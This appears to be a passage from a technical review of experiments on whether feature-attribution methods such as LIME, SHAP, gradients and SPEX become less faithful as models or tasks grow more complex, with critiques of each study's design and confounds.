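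A more capable model can also compute a simpler function. A weak network might memorise the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which takes 10,000 entries, and answer at random for larger numbers. A better network might add numbers of any length by the rule taught in school, and its function would have a shorter description. Similarly, a classifier that has stopped relying on snow, watermarks and hospital tags may follow fewer rules than one that uses them all. The premise that more capable models compute more complex functions is therefore an empirical claim, and it may be true only for some tasks.

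A function may have a short description that no one can find. No program can compute the length of the shortest description, called the Kolmogorov complexity, for every function. Even if a network's billions of weights implement a simple rule, its developer may have no practical way to discover it.

### Explaining and understanding

In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that complexity does not make neural networks unexplainable, because familiar philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to them as they do to other phenomena. On one such account, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions, and on another it means describing the mechanism that produced it. Someone can derive a network's output from its weights, its input and the rules of its calculation, so these explain the output. Greater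 complexity only makes the explanation harder to understand.

They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original explanation and can be exact or approximate. On this view, Rudin's claim is true of a complete and exact interpretation, but a doctor or developer rarely needs one. Someone who asks why a photograph was labelled "wolf" and not "husky" may only need to know that the snow made the difference, however many parameters the network has.

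This reply supports the claim that complex models can be explained, but not that every attribution is a good explanation. In the product of ten inputs, a user still can't learn from the Shapley value of 0.1 what deleting one input would do.

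## Experiments that vary the complexity of the task or model

Trained networks may behave differently from a formula such as the product of ten inputs. To find out whether attributions get worse in practice, researchers need tasks they can make harder while still knowing the right answer.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy 64 × 64-pixel images and trained networks to classify the images. Only the shapes' pixels carry information about the class, so an ideal attribution map highlights nothing else.

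| Problem | What determines the class | Signal strength in plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T at the upper left or an L at the lower right, added to the noise | 0.03 |
| Multiplicative | the same two shapes, but they scale the noise | 0.64 (on a different scale) |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L in a random position and orientation | 0.575 |
| XOR | both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background; the class depends on whether they match | 0.10 |

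The experiments used logistic regression, a four-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network. Logistic regression can solve only the linear problem. The experiments compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that ignore the model: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. One measure was the share of the total score that fell on the shapes.

On the linear problem, most methods did about equally well for all three models. On the other problems, the results varied more, and no architecture was always the hardest to explain. Maps for the convolutional network were better when the shapes moved, while those for the fully connected network were better on the multiplicative and XOR problems. When the background was smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, an edge detector beat nearly every attribution method on the moving shapes and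 on XOR.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe show their results as box plots and don't give numbers for the size of any drop. In the main experiment, they report a decline from the simplest to the most complex architecture in only a few cases. The decline was more consistent in a version with 8 × 8 images, again except for the moving shapes.

The problems differ in signal strength and shape size as well as in their rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. The researchers adjusted the signal until the networks were accurate enough, which left the moving shapes with 19 times the signal strength of the linear ones. They acknowledge that this made the shapes very conspicuous, which helps an edge detector. Before blurring, a moving shape covers 1.6% of the image, while the two shapes in the other problems cover 12.5%, so a map of random numbers gets a much lower share on the moving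 shapes.

### Rules that combine several objects

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) kept the pictures similar and varied the rule for labeling them. Each picture had a black background and some combination of a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random positions. Two simple rules each depended on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". Five complex rules each depended on several objects. One required both boxes, and another depended on the small box when the large box was present and on the letter when it was absent. Every network was at least 90% accurate on every combination of objects, so the networks had largely learned the intended rules.

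They counted a map as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects. For the simple rules, most methods averaged above one half, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation didn't. For the complex rules, every method's average fell. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT were close to one half, and Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP dropped further. The paper plots these averages but doesn't give the numbers, so the size of each drop can only be judged against the threshold.

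Kim and colleagues also recorded each method's score on the combination of objects where it did worst. These worst-case scores fell more sharply, and were much lower for the complex rules than for the simple ones. Only LRP-ε on the two-box rule stayed above one half for every combination that included both relevant and irrelevant objects. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores were far below one half even for the simple rules.

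In the main test, the networks for complex rules had two more layers than those for simple rules, because the smaller networks couldn't learn the complex rules well enough. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG16 and AlexNet, and both the average and worst-case scores fell again, so the extra layers probably don't explain the decline. The amount of training data still differed, with at most 24,000 images for a simple rule and 150,000 for four of the complex ones.

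Part of the decline may also come from how the benchmark defines the right answer. Under the rule in which the large box determines whether the small box or the letter matters, 13 of 15 methods did worst on pictures with the large box, the letter B and no small box. For these pictures, the benchmark requires the map to highlight only the large box. But this rule is the same function for which Huang and Marques-Silva found that an irrelevant input has a Shapley value of 1/8. If both letters are equally likely and each box is present half the time, the exact Shapley values are −1/4 for the large box, −3/8 for the missing small box and 1/8 for the letter. A correct Shapley attribution would give the letter a third of the credit, by magnitude, that falls on visible objects. However, most methods gave the letter more than the large box, which Shapley values don't justify either.

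### Formulas with known contributions

In their largest test, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used 2,000 generated formulas instead of trained models. The formulas had 2 to 1,024 features, with interactions of at most three features. Each formula is a sum of terms, so each term's contribution can be calculated. When features share a term, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the features' scores before comparing the total with the term's true contribution, so a method is not penalized for how it divides credit among interacting features.

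The error of all five methods tested rose with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions. These trends appear only in graphs. Each method's trend also comes from a different set of formulas, because SHAP produced an explanation for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%. LIME even seemed to improve as features were added, because the many-feature formulas it could explain were the simpler ones.

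For SHAP, the interactions themselves can't cause the rising error. Linearity means that the scores of features that share terms depend only on those terms. Completeness means that these scores add up to the combined value of the terms minus its average, which Carmichael and Scheirer add back. Exact Shapley values with marginal removal would therefore have no error on any of the 2,000 formulas, whatever the order of interaction. The errors they found must come from how the software estimated the scores or the averages. These errors are evidence that estimation gets harder, but they don't show whether one number per feature is enough.

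Carmichael and Scheirer also tested models trained on real data, comparing generalized additive models (GAMs) with neural networks that used the same groups of features. A GAM adds up smooth curves, each depending on one feature or a small group. The errors below are cosine distances, where 0 means the scores have exactly the right proportions.

| Data | LIME, GAM | LIME, neural network | SHAP, GAM | SHAP, neural network |
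|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.709 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.781 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Home equity loans | 0.949 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits (120 pixels) | not tested | 0.253 | not tested | 0.049 |

LIME did much worse on the GAMs, usually considered the simpler models. SHAP was nearly exact on the three tabular datasets and less accurate on the digits, which have many more features. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that methods that fail on their models shouldn't be expected to work on ordinary networks, which have more interactions of higher order. This is a reasonable warning, but the results don't support a general rule that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models.

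### Four sizes of one language model

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of model size, as distinct from task difficulty, in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*. They classified text with four versions of the language model DeBERTaV3, which have between 22 and 304 million parameters. In the MNLI and e-SNLI datasets, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoS-e, it has to choose among five possible answers to a common-sense question. They computed LIME scores for 100 examples from each dataset, and measured comprehensiveness and the overlap between the highest-scoring words and the words that people had highlighted.

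| Dataset | Model | Comprehensiveness | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | smallest | 0.785 | no highlights | 87.8% |
| MNLI | largest | 0.823 | no highlights | 90.2% |
| e-SNLI | smallest | 0.726 | 0.282 | 92.0% |
| e-SNLI | largest | 0.778 | 0.256 | 93.2% |
| CoS-e | smallest | 0.304 | 0.233 | 33.1% |
| CoS-e | largest | 0.391 | 0.230 | 37.8% |

Contrary to the common argument, the largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset. But with so few examples, only the increase on CoS-e is clearly more than chance. If we treat the two models' samples as independent, the increase is about 3 times its standard error on CoS-e, 1.6 times on e-SNLI and 1.1 times on MNLI.

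Even the increase on CoS-e may not mean that the scores became more faithful, because greater confidence in the predicted answer could produce all of it. If deleting the top words always removes 80% of that answer's probability, comprehensiveness is 0.304 for a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.38, and about 0.39 for one that gives it 0.49. Deleting random words from the same examples would help to show how much of the increase came from LIME's choice of words.

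Accuracy rose with model size but agreement with people didn't, and Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations are misaligned with the models' internal processes. This inference assumes that larger models become more accurate by relying on the words that people highlight. A model can also improve by using a word that the annotators ignored, and a faithful attribution would then agree with them less. Overlap measures plausibility, so a flat result is compatible with both faithful and unfaithful scores. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so there was also little reason to expect a visible change in the overlap.

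Heyen and colleagues recognise that their two measures seem to contradict each other. They point out that removing words from a pair of sentences in the "neither" category often leaves a pair that still belongs in that category, so comprehensiveness can be low even when LIME chose the right words. They also note that 304 million parameters is small for a language model.

### Interactions in long prompts

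An attribution explains a single number, so explaining a model that writes text requires first turning its output into a number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's answer to the full prompt, masks parts of the prompt, and measures how probable the same answer still is. The parts can be tokens (words or pieces of words), sentences or whole documents.

Kang and colleagues want to score interactions as well as single parts. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the praise depends on the two words together. To describe such cases, let $s_i$ be 1 if part $i$ is present and −1 if it is masked. Every function of the masks is a sum over sets of parts $T$:

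$$f = \sum_T F(T) \prod_{i \in T} s_i$$

For AND and OR, this gives

$$f_{\text{AND}} = \tfrac14 (1 + s_a + s_b + s_a s_b), \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = \tfrac14 (3 + s_a + s_b - s_a s_b)$$

The two functions have the same coefficients for the single inputs, but their coefficients for the pair have opposite signs. The pair coefficients therefore distinguish the two functions, as the group scores from You et al. do.

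A prompt with $n$ parts has $2^n$ coefficients, too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that most of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts, usually fewer than five. Its masks are designed so that each large coefficient leaves a recognisable pattern of sign changes in the outputs. SPEX decodes these patterns with an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels. With the settings in the paper, a prompt of 1,000 parts needs roughly 38,000 model runs. Checking every set of five parts separately would be impractical, because there are about 8 trillion of them.

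Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering datasets with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used the scores to predict the models' outputs for 10,000 new random masks per example and measured the accuracy of these predictions by $R^2$. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single score.

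For the product of $d$ inputs, single scores do much worse on this measure than on average error. The best possible list of single scores for that function has an $R^2$ of $d/(2^d - 1)$, which is 0.67 for two inputs and 0.01 for ten. A gain of 20% suggests that single scores missed something real in these prompts, but it may understate how much, because SPEX would also miss interactions that are numerous or involve many parts. Random masks also delete about half of the prompt, so the results describe the model's behaviour on badly damaged text.

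On HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several articles, the interactions overlapped with the sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only which text was necessary, not which combinations mattered, so their marks can't confirm that SPEX found the right interactions. It also reports that a later method, apparently *ProxySPEX* (2025), reached similar faithfulness with a tenth of the model calls, which would be about 4,000 calls for 1,000 parts. Neither result shows the effect of model size. To test that, researchers would have to measure the same gain on the same prompts with a smaller and a larger model.

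### What changes along with size

Comparisons between large language models usually vary several things at once. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports an AUROC for token attributions of 0.84 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. It concludes that more accurate models have more faithful attributions, and reports a correlation of 0.80 between the models' published accuracy and one of its attribution measures. With only three models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The models also came from three companies and differ in training data and design.

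*ICE* (2026) compared attributions for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5-7B in several languages and found faithfulness scores from 12.0% to 82.7%. When it measured faithfulness by deleting tokens, no model was best in every language. GPT-2 splits Hindi into about eight times as many tokens and French into fewer than twice as many, but its gradient attributions scored 66% on Hindi and only 15.8% on French. So having more features didn't reliably lower the scores. *ICE* puts the differences down to combinations of model, language, dataset and removal method, and doesn't rank the languages.

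*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses attribution to compare how smaller and larger models distribute importance over the parts of a prompt, and concludes that larger models attend more to the task. The study does not test the attributions themselves, so its conclusion assumes that they are equally trustworthy at each model size.

A better-designed study tests another kind of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to explain their answers by rewriting the input so that the answer would change. After controlling for model family, dataset and prompting, faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This result doesn't carry over to feature attribution, because the model being explained also writes the explanation, and larger models are better at writing them. A search found no similar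 comparison across model sizes for token attribution in models with billions of parameters.

Such a series would have to deal with several confounds:

- Accuracy usually rises with size. More confident outputs have further to fall when words disappear, and a test restricted to correct answers would include harder examples for the larger model.
- Different training data can teach models different cues, so the correct scores differ too.
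- Longer inputs need more scores, and the number of features alone can affect sampling error, chance agreement and measures of instability.
- Architecture often changes too, as it did when Krishna and colleagues compared logistic regression with neural networks.
- Larger models take longer to run, so a fixed budget buys fewer samples for LIME or SHAP.

Researchers could train one architecture at several sizes on the same data, with a planted rule like those of Kim and colleagues, and confirm that every model follows the rule. They could then compare each attribution with random scores, using the same prompts and the same number of model runs at each size. If the attributions were worse for larger models, explanations other than size would be much less plausible.

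### Robust networks of the same size

Some experiments hold the network's size constant and change the function it computes. A network is adversarially robust if only a large change to an image alters the predicted class. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on steep gradients, which produced networks with the same number of parameters but different robustness. Gradient maps for the more robust networks showed more of the structures visible in the photographs.

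Etmann and colleagues measured this by the alignment of the image $x$ with its gradient map:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}$$

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the alignment $\alpha$ equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. For example, both are $7/\sqrt{13}$, or about 1.94, for the model $3a + 2b$ at $a = 1$, $b = 2$. A more robust linear classifier must therefore have a better-aligned gradient. On ImageNet, the networks' median alignment also rose with their median robustness. Within a single network, however, images farther from the boundary didn't have visibly better alignment.

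A program that copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment, so alignment doesn't measure faithfulness. But another of their measurements bears on the accuracy of gradient times input. In the least robust ImageNet network, the total of these scores was typically about 40% of the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival. In the most robust network, it was almost 100%. (One sentence in the paper assigns these figures to handwritten digits, but the surrounding analysis shows that they belong to ImageNet.) These are medians over many images, so the totals for individual images may still be wrong. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the ImageNet networks closer to linear. On handwritten digits, strong penalties made the networks less linear, and the alignment stopped rising.

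Kim and colleagues also repeated their test with adversarially trained networks. When the rule was simple, the gradient and SmoothGrad found the relevant object more reliably than before. But all methods still did worse on the complex rules, which combine several objects, than on the simple ones.
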